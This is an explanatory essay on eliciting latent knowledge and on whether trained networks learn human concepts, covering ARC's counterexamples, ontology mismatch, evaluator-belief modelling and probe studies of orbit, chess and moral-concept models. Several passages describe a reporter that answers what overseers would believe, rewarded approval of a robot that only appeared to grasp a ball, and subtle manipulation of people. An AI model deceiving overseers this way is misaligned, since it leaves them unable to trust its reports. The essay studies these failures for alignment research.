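ARC treats its research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. One such situation, however unlikely, defeats the proposal, because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case.

The first proposals involved better data. For example, AI assistants could teach people more about the vault so that they could label harder cases. But a simulator could imitate these better-informed people, and it would still be wrong about any trick they didn't understand. In the extreme, people could adopt whichever net predicts best. That net might have no variable for diamonds, and people could then label only the video itself.

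ARC therefore considered penalties that would make training favor the translator, such as a penalty on complexity. The translator looks simpler because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends only on the human model, but the translator gets longer as the predictor's ontology gets further from the human one. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room, and the predictor represents only physical fields. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to solid objects, and then to people. If each step takes 3 million bits to specify and the simulator takes 10 million (invented figures), a translator with three steps is shorter than the simulator, but one with four is longer. ARC admits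 that this example isn't realistic and that the translator can't keep getting longer indefinitely, since the physical world has only finite complexity.

A penalty on computing time seems more promising, but it can still favor the simulator. A translator can reuse the predictor's work on where the diamond is, while a simulator has to go through a person's reasoning from the beginning. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the answer depends on even 1% of them, the translator must read 100 billion variables, and simulating the human reasoning might take much less computation. ARC found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones because somebody might devise training questions that are hard for a simulator and easy for a translator.

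A third penalty uses the order of the predictor's calculations. If the predictor computes events in the order they occur, it represents the theft before it finishes the video. A translator can then answer early, while a simulator needs the finished video, so training could penalise reporters that answer late.

But sometimes what people will believe is settled before the truth is. Suppose a thief rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and only later decides whether to take it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain will answer sooner than the translator, and it will be wrong if the thief takes the diamond.

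In early 2022 the centre held a contest for further proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge). One winning proposal was to require continuity. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond. This takes one second the first time and half as long each time after that, so by the tenth theft it takes about two milliseconds and fits between two frames of the video. A translator would report all ten thefts, but a simulator would report the first nine and then report that the diamond is safe, although the tenth theft is almost the same as the ninth. Training could penalise such abrupt changes in the reports.

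The difficulty is defining a small change. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change to its state but a large change in what that state represents, so an honest translator's output would also have to change abruptly. Whether a change is smooth can depend on the choice of variables, as with singular limits.

These counterexamples show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, but any of them might still work on the systems people actually build. Paul Christiano, one of the ARC report's three authors, put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

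### When the ontologies differ

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the conditions that make the problem hardest. The predictor's net is far larger than the human one, and the translation between them is long and slow to compute, whereas a person's reasoning is short and fast to imitate. Any pressure towards short or fast reporters therefore favours the simulator, even though the centre assumes that a correct translation exists, as it would for a concept that is a natural latent.

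A predictor based on unfamiliar physics is the easiest case to picture, though ARC thinks it unlikely. A machine might instead predict a society using principles about how ideas spread, with no variables for what any individual wants. A translator would then have to reconstruct each person's wishes from those principles. ARC worries most about a messy mismatch, in which the machine's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than ours, and people may not recognise them as concepts at all.

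There may also be no single correct translation. In one of the report's examples, the overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the machine's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and the overseers can explain this only by miasma, ARC would like the machine to say that miasma was present. If somebody had poisoned all ten guests, it should say that miasma wasn't the cause. But people also thought that miasma smelled. Flu virus and a foul smell can each occur without the other, so whether a room contains miasma depends on which part of the old concept one keeps. (The point about smell is not from the report.) ARC regards cases like this as philosophical problems and leaves them out of its goal.

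"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a rough plan for guiding a powerful system using only plain questions. A person asks the machine about the next 24 hours, including whether they will be fed and unharmed, rather than how good the distant future will be. They use the answers to choose which possible future version of themselves should decide next, and that version chooses another in the same way. After many steps, someone who has had much longer to think judges the machine's long-term plans. The translation then has to cover "fed" and "unharmed", but not "a good life", which people can work out for themselves.

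Subtle manipulation is a danger for this plan because it might not show up in any of the plain answers. ARC imagines a ten-second advertisement that leads someone, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. ARC tentatively proposes comparing that person with versions of them who saw other advertisements. If almost all of those versions reject a life of making paperclips, the machine should not treat it as what the person wants.

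### Where the extra information would come from

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the report, examines what would follow if someone solved the problem. It considers a question that has a true answer in every case under discussion, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. People can label some easy cases without error. Given those labels and a suitable predictor, an automatic method must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may make the opposite mistake. It must also answer "yes" in at least one case that isn't easy.

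Anyone with such a method could apply it repeatedly, each time adding the newly answered cases to the labelled ones and training another predictor on a different task. Every "yes" is correct, so the labelled collection stays free of error. If they can always find another suitable predictor, they could continue until the collection covers every case.

The result would be a method that extends a human concept to situations nobody has imagined. The post argues that this requires information about what people value. Suppose that surgery turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs all work, but no food on Earth can sustain it, so it will starve. Most owners would object, yet few would care if someone did the same to a diamond. To determine that "healthy" no longer describes the dog well while "in the vault" still fits the diamond, the method needs information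 about why people care about each. The labels covered only simple facts about easy cases, so it is unclear where this information would come from.

One commenter answered that it came from the assumptions. Assuming that every case has a true answer means assuming that something has already settled how the concept extends. The commenter thought this was unnecessary because a reporter could label some cases ambiguous. A planner that requires a clear "yes" would then steer towards situations where the question has a clear answer. The reply was that recognising ambiguity also requires knowledge of values. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless, but mirroring it is fatal, and geometry alone doesn't explain the difference.

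Another participant thought that the argument started with only unambiguous cases and later added, without acknowledgment, cases whose meaning depends on human purposes. If those cases are included from the start, there is little reason to believe that a suitable predictor will always be available. Others suggested that the process might settle on a limited set, such as the labelled cases and whatever follows from them under weak assumptions, or that people can learn concepts reliably from very few examples if they don't treat the learner as a black box.

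The post doesn't claim to prove impossibility, and it concedes that the repeated process might not reach every case. If there are infinitely many cases and successive rounds add a quarter of them, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on, the total will never exceed half. The argument therefore seems weak against a method that may decline to answer. It is much stronger against one that must handle every case, including those the labels leave open, just as photographs of diamonds left open whether carbon-14 counts.

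The missing information could also come from the predictor, which learns from far more than the labels. A predictor trained on videos of people feeding their dogs would have some basis for inferring that they want the dogs to be able to eat. Somebody would still have to find that information among the predictor's variables and connect it to the word "healthy", which is the original problem.

### A mismatch of ontologies or a human error

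We can also describe the failure in the vault without mentioning ontologies, as a mistake by overseers who want the real diamond to be safe but approve whenever the video shows it.

An alignment researcher has pointed out that the two descriptions are formally interchangeable. Let U be the overseers' goal in human terms, and let d be the process that turns a goal into behaviour, including any mistakes. What the machine observes is d(U). It needs a version of the goal in its own terms, U′. Now define a second process, d′, that first translates U′ into human terms and then applies d. By construction,

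d′(U′) = d(U)

The translation can therefore be part of the account of the goal or of the account of the errors, and we cannot tell which from behaviour alone.

Calling it an error doesn't remove the need for translation. A complete psychology of human mistakes, stated in human terms, would recover U but not U′. Anyone who had the translation could ask the predictor about the diamond, and would have less need for the psychology.

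*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from evaluators' errors. It cites an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the designers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have treated the approval as approval of grasping.

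Formally, a person cares about certain features of behaviour and gives feature i a weight Rᵢ. If λᵢ is the amount of the feature that is really present and εᵢ is the amount the evaluator believes is present, then

true value = Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ

evaluator's score = Σᵢ εᵢRᵢ

A designer who knows ε can solve for the weights, given enough scores, and then use λ to calculate the true value.

In one example, an evaluator judges pieces of computer code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees four pieces and misses a vulnerability in one of them. The scores then give no information about how much weight the evaluator gives to vulnerabilities, and a system that learned from them could conclude that vulnerabilities are good. Adding a piece with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity.

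Suppose, using invented scores, that the evaluator gives 1 to code that seems valid and seems to have no other feature, and −4 to valid code with an obvious vulnerability. Validity must then have a weight of 1 and vulnerability a weight of −5. If the evaluator missed a vulnerability in the first piece, its true value is −4. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that really occurs can be written as a weighted sum of the combinations the evaluator believed they saw.

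Designers who model an evaluator's beliefs are in effect building a human simulator on purpose, to separate what people believe from what they want. Nobody has an exact model of those beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace it if a linear map (one that only forms weighted sums) turns the richer model's features into the human ones and also reproduces the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest building the richer model from a large AI system's internal variables, partly because researchers have used linear methods to find human-interpretable features in language models.

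This is a promising way to learn the weights, but it still relies on λ. For the vault, λ includes whether the diamond is really there, which is what the translator was supposed to report. A system could learn exactly how much its overseers value the diamond and still need a translation to find it in the predictor's model.

### Tests on language models

Language models are convenient for testing reporters because researchers can choose questions whose answers they know. They are also a fairly easy case, since they learned from human text and the questions use human concepts. *MechELK* (2026) sets out a test on three open models. Part of it uses 1,200 factual questions and "quirky" models, which researchers trained to give wrong answers while retaining the right ones. The test scores each method by how often it recovers the right answer.

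However, a right answer doesn't prove that a reporter has read the model's internal state, because the reporter may have worked out the answer independently. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined systems in which one language model describes another's internal state in words. On some tasks, the descriptions seemed to contain nothing that the describing model couldn't have got from the other model's input. This resembles ARC's simulator, which answers from the evidence without using the predictor's knowledge.

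Consistent answers are not proof either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models said about themselves with how they behaved. A model's answers were very stable, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, but they described other models about as well as they described the model that gave them. Removing pressure to give socially desirable answers did not restore self-knowledge. The self-ratings did contain some information, but a high rating could indicate more of a trait in one model and less of it in another. Anyone using the ratings must first learn how each model's ratings relate to its behavior.

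*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It inferred a model's belief about an event from a large number of responses, then checked how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability could recover. The best models' stated probabilities recovered over 90%, so their statements fit the rest of their behaviour well. Weak models did much worse. But a human simulator could also pass this test if it based all its responses on what a person would conclude.

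*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes using the distinction during training. A model learns to respond under evaluators of varying quality, and in deployment its users ask it to respond as if to an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model extrapolates correctly beyond the best evaluator in its training. It could instead learn to imitate a slightly more careful person, who would still believe a good enough fake.

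## Human concepts in trained neural networks

Nobody can list the variables that an ideal reporter should find in a language model, but physicists know exactly which law governs a simulated planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a neural network on planetary orbits. Kepler described the shapes of orbits, and Newton later found the force that explains them. The experiment tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn that force.

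### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and their star at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each record. The network had 109 million adjustable parameters, and on new solar systems its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

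They then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a new task. If it had organised its knowledge around Newton's mechanics, a few examples of the force on a planet should have been enough for it to work out the rest. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the others poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its answers followed. The true law is

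F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

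Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves from 20 million games of the board game Othello, until around 90% or more of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned these networks to report the whole board, the reported board was often wrong, but its legal moves often matched those on the real board. The networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike, which was all their training required. A machine trained only to predict what people say might similarly merge situations that lead people to say the same thing, though this is an inference from a board game.

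### When the force law appears

Accurate prediction can't identify a law if rival laws fit the data equally well. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares two laws of attraction. Under one, a body's acceleration falls with the square of its distance from the centre, and under the other it grows in proportion to the distance. In suitable units, both laws give an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1. A body that starts there with a speed of 1, at right angles to the pull, moves in the same circle at the same speed under either law, so even an endless recording of its motion would not show which law is true.

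A different experiment can distinguish the two laws. If someone releases the body from rest at a distance of 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. In Yuan and Liu's example, a sensor with a typical error of 0.1 measures the distance shortly afterwards, when the two predictions differ by about 0.138. A single release would lead to the wrong law about 25% of the time, and averaging ten releases would do so about 1.5% of the time.

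The orbits in Vafa and colleagues' data varied a great deal, so this ambiguity can't fully explain their result. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found more specific causes. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. No network can calculate an inverse-square force without an accurate distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

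Even then, the force appeared precisely only when they restricted how much of the past the network received. Under Newton's laws, two successive positions and the acceleration are enough to calculate the next position, to a good approximation:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that receives only two positions therefore has to calculate something equivalent to the acceleration. One that receives 100 can work out the ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. Liu and colleagues measured how well a weighted sum of each network's internal values could reproduce the force and the dimensions of the ellipse:

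| | Network that receives 2 positions | Network that receives 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in force accounted for | 99.9% | About 90% |
| Variation in the ellipse's dimensions accounted for | About 90% | 99.8% |
| Error in predicted orbits | Higher | Lower |

The network that made better predictions had a worse representation of force, so a machine's predictions can improve without its variables getting closer to those of the best human theory. In principle, each network contains enough information to calculate the other's variables, as we would expect from the theorem about Alice and Bob, but a weighted sum does not recover them accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

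Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute that the original network missed the force. They repeated the experiment but kept the trained network fixed and trained only a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values fitted to predict the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.45 for a probe on the raw input and 0.05 for full fine-tuning.

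Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning had destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. The original training had included stars of many masses, but every fine-tuning example had a star of the same mass. The network could fit these examples without the general physics, and its internal record of speed and distance deteriorated. In a simulated supernova, the network predicted the explosion badly, and a linear probe's estimates of the energy were wrong by 140% on average. Fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, but this overstated what the network had learned in its original training, because it learned the energy from the new examples.

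The orbit results conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.91 means the probe accounts for about 83% of the variation in force, a little less than in Liu and colleagues' network with 100 positions. The probe's average error was 24.5%, while the Sun's pull on the Earth varies by only about 7% over a year. So the network does seem to represent the force, but only roughly, and fine-tuning does not make use of it. The fine-tuning test may be more relevant to giving a machine a goal, although none of these papers applies its results to that problem. Builders would probably train the machine further, and a concept it already had would help only if the extra training used that concept and left it intact.

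A model can also contain a concept that doesn't show in its output. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested six pretrained video models, and five reproduced all the physical laws in the test when given two seconds of earlier video. To generate the right video, a model needs to carry each object's current state from one stretch of video to the next, as well as apply the law of motion. Two models trained from scratch for the study fitted the data more closely but failed on new scenes that the pretrained models could handle.

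### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in its network. They defined 116 concepts, such as whether a player has both bishops, and took others from Stockfish, a chess engine designed by human programmers. For each concept, they trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They repeated this for each of the network's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and at many points during its training.

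Probes recovered many of the concepts at least in part. Most probes had low accuracy until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly from layer to layer through the first ten or so of the network's 20 layers, then levelled off. The network's relative values for pawns, knights and the other pieces also settled close to those human players use.

But some human concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's network as it got stronger. Probes predicted Stockfish's score for threats more accurately at first, then less accurately. After 100,000 training steps, the later layers also became less useful for predicting its score for material, the total worth of the pieces. Errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score may help explain why. In the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White, Black was always about to lose the queen in an exchange. Stockfish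 handles such captures in its search through future moves, while McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to anticipate them. If so, the network had a related concept that took more into account than the human one, somewhat like the corrected theory in Schaffner's account of reduction.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a steeper decline in a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tested six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). Their best probes were right about 80–85% of the time in the early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, not far from guessing. They conclude that the representations the network uses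 to win games diverge from human thinking.

That conclusion may be too strong. The last layers have to produce a move, and a concept that helped to evaluate the position may no longer be needed by then. McGrath and colleagues considered this as a possible explanation for AlphaZero's later layers, and also considered that those layers might calculate things outside the human list. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined the moves that each layer of another chess network would produce, and found that the influence of most of Stockfish's concepts fluctuated in the early layers and became much steadier in the middle ones. So the answer depends partly on whether one measures the concepts a layer contains or the moves it would produce.

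Lomasov and colleagues also used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960 positions. For knight outposts, for example, accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the network had memorised patterns, but the probes may also have learned the peculiarities of ordinary positions. The new dataset was also small, with only 40 positions for each concept.

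### Concepts a network contains and concepts it uses

Stockfish's "imbalance" score compares the two sides' combinations of pieces. McGrath and colleagues could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one. They also used several of Stockfish's scores together to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions. Imbalance had almost no weight in that prediction, so it apparently made little difference to AlphaZero's evaluation.

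A probe can find a concept in a part of a network that has no effect on the output. Suppose a network has two internal values, a and b, that both always equal the number of pawns by which White is ahead, and that its output is 3a. A probe can read White's pawn lead perfectly from b, although b affects nothing. No probe could reveal this difference between a and b, because they are equal in every position the network is given. To find it, someone has to change one value without changing the other. Increasing a by 1 raises the output by 3, while increasing b by 1 leaves it unchanged.

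Researchers do this in real networks by adding a multiple of a concept's direction to the internal values while the network is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of internal values at some layer, v is a vector in the direction that the concept appears to occupy, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. If the network uses the concept, the output should shift in the way the concept implies, and more so as α grows. A random vector of the same length should have less effect.

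Intervening with a large α can push the network into a state that no real input would produce, and one direction can carry several concepts at once. Intervention also can't show that the concept is the intended one. A direction for "the camera shows a diamond" would pass the same tests as one for "the diamond is in the vault" unless the tests included a faked video. This is the same problem as telling the translator from the simulator.

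The distinction probably matters for goals too, though these experiments did not involve any. If builders tied a machine's goal to a variable like b, further training could make b less accurate without hurting the machine's performance, because its predictions would not depend on b's accuracy.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A probe can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that human players lacked. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines it had considered. For each concept they looked for a direction v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfied

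v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal values along the preferred and inferior lines. Such a direction represents something that the better plan has more of. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.)

The candidate concepts then went through two filters. The first kept a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could reconstruct the concept's direction. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving roughly 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

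Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

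Together, the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a small pawn move, then retreats the bishop. Three moves after the retreat, the pawn's new position makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster had instead moved the bishop straight to the retreat square.

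Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample was tiny, and the players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier or because the first set prompted them to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped to separate these explanations. The filters also selected for concepts that were easy to teach to a network, so the result provides little evidence about the concepts they removed.

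Still, it suggests that enlarging the human ontology is another way to deal with a mismatch. The grandmasters gained some ability to apply the concepts, but Schut and colleagues found it hard to describe what the positions had in common. This ability may be enough to play better chess, but it would be a weak basis for checking a machine's plans, since an overseer would need to know when a concept did not apply.

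Automatic explanations have since made some progress. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scored language models' explanations of engine moves by whether their ideas carried over to new positions. The models did poorly when asked directly, often describing surface features of the board. Another method looks for properties that are present after the engine's move but absent after the human move. It nearly tripled the average score without further training, and also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

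### Whether networks converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that images, texts and sounds are all partial observations of one underlying reality, and that as networks of different designs improve, they come to represent that reality in the same way. If the hypothesis is right, a more capable machine should have a less alien ontology.

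The main evidence comes from giving two networks the same items, such as pictures to one and their captions to the other, and comparing which items each network places closest to a given item (its neighbours). With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues found more overlap between better models. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that performance and similarity are linked only on this measure, and that researchers still disagree about what the networks are converging to.

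*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, tested how much of the similarity between networks could be due to chance. Bigger networks can get higher similarity scores regardless of what they have learned, partly because they have more layers to compare. Two 40-layer networks have 1,600 pairs of layers, and the best of 1,600 scores will be high even if every match is accidental. Shuffling the items shows how high the scores get by chance, which gives a baseline to correct for. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction removed most of the growth with scale in overall similarity, but the growth in shared neighbours remained. This means that larger networks agree more about which items are close together, but not about how close they are.

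That gap could be serious when a concept is used as a goal, since uneven spacing alone changed the corridor robot's choices under risk. Two networks might agree on which acts are most like cruelty and still imply different trade-offs, although nobody has tested this.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. An internal state that responds to both diamonds and good fakes could represent "diamond" with occasional errors, or "diamond or good fake" with no errors. Correlations between networks can't show which concept is represented, because the states of two networks could correlate perfectly while both represent "diamond or good fake". The paper suggests studying how a network uses a representation in its tasks.

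The critic who disputed the gas example in 2026 accepts that current networks are becoming more alike, but attributes this to the data they share. Photographs and text record what people chose to notice. Satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed around their own theories, so adding more kinds of data gives a broader view, but still of the world as people measure it. Simple features such as edge detectors may be close to optimal for any system that processes images, but this doesn't show that different systems would share a concept of a dog.

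One reply reported small experiments in which a network trained on a text collection small enough to memorise learned nothing that carried over to new material, while the same design trained on a collection too large to memorise learned concepts that applied to unfamiliar novels. What a network learns therefore seems to depend on pressure to compress as well as on the data.

AlphaZero is the strongest evidence against the shared-data explanation, because it rediscovered much of human chess knowledge without human games. This evidence is limited because the rules of chess already define the pieces and the aim, and because McGrath and colleagues mostly tested concepts that people had already thought of, on positions from human games. Separate training runs also differed. In one famous opening position, two runs gave 89% and 93% of their preference to one reply, and two others gave 86% and 89%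 to another. Human experts consider the replies about equally good, so this may show only that networks diverge when the choice makes little difference. That explanation fits the orbit networks less well, because networks trained on the same kind of data learned either an ellipse or a force, depending on how many past positions they received.

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the overlap in training data and the capability of the networks independently. The results would favour convergence on the structure of the world if networks with no human-selected data in common became more alike as they improved, and if a direction found in one could be translated and used to steer another. For example, some of these networks could be trained by self-play and others on readings from unfamiliar sensors. Shared data would be the better explanation if similarity increased with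 the overlap in data but stopped growing with capability once the overlap was fixed.

Shared data might be less of a worry for values than for physics. A machine can learn about consent only from people or records of them, so any system that understands consent will share some data with us. The danger would come later, if most of the machine's training data came from other sources.

### Moral concepts in language models

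In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined moral concepts in seven language models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and before this training they had only learned to predict text. The concepts came from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

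To find a direction for care, for example, researchers averaged a model's activations over short scenarios about care and subtracted the average over scenarios about other moral foundations or mere breaches of convention. They checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. The models separated the foundations in a way that matched human judgements. This pattern was already present in the base models, and further training changed it selectively.

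Yu and colleagues also found that they could predictably shift a model's moral judgements by adding either a foundation's direction or a few finer-grained features related to it to the model's activations. This is better evidence than probes alone because it shows that the directions affect the models' outputs, but it doesn't show that the models would apply the concepts well in unfamiliar cases.

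*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compared models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The five foundations had distinct directions at both sizes, and the larger model's representations were more robust to disturbance. The directions were also similar to one another. Their average cosine in the 7-billion-parameter model was between 0.72 and 0.85, depending on the layer, which corresponds to angles of 32 to 44 degrees, whereas random directions in so large a space would be nearly at right angles. The common part seems to mark a text as morally significant in general. Steering a model along one of these directions would therefore also push it a long way along the other four. Yu and colleagues' method subtracts the other foundations, which should avoid much of this because the common part largely cancels.

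By the measure used in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the sanctity foundation was stable in 29 of the larger model's 32 layers, while the fairness foundation was stable in only seven. The relations between moral frameworks did not match Moral Foundations Theory at either size, so the models had distinct moral concepts, but these were not related to each other quite as they are in the theory.

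These results are mildly encouraging about increases in model size, but 70 billion parameters is small by the standards of late 2026, and all the models learned their moral concepts from human writing. A harder test would follow one model through long training on tasks where success does not depend on human judgement, and repeat the interventions at each stage. It would need to include cases on which people disagree or have no settled view, because a concept such as fairness could keep the same direction for ordinary examples while the model came to classify new ones differently.
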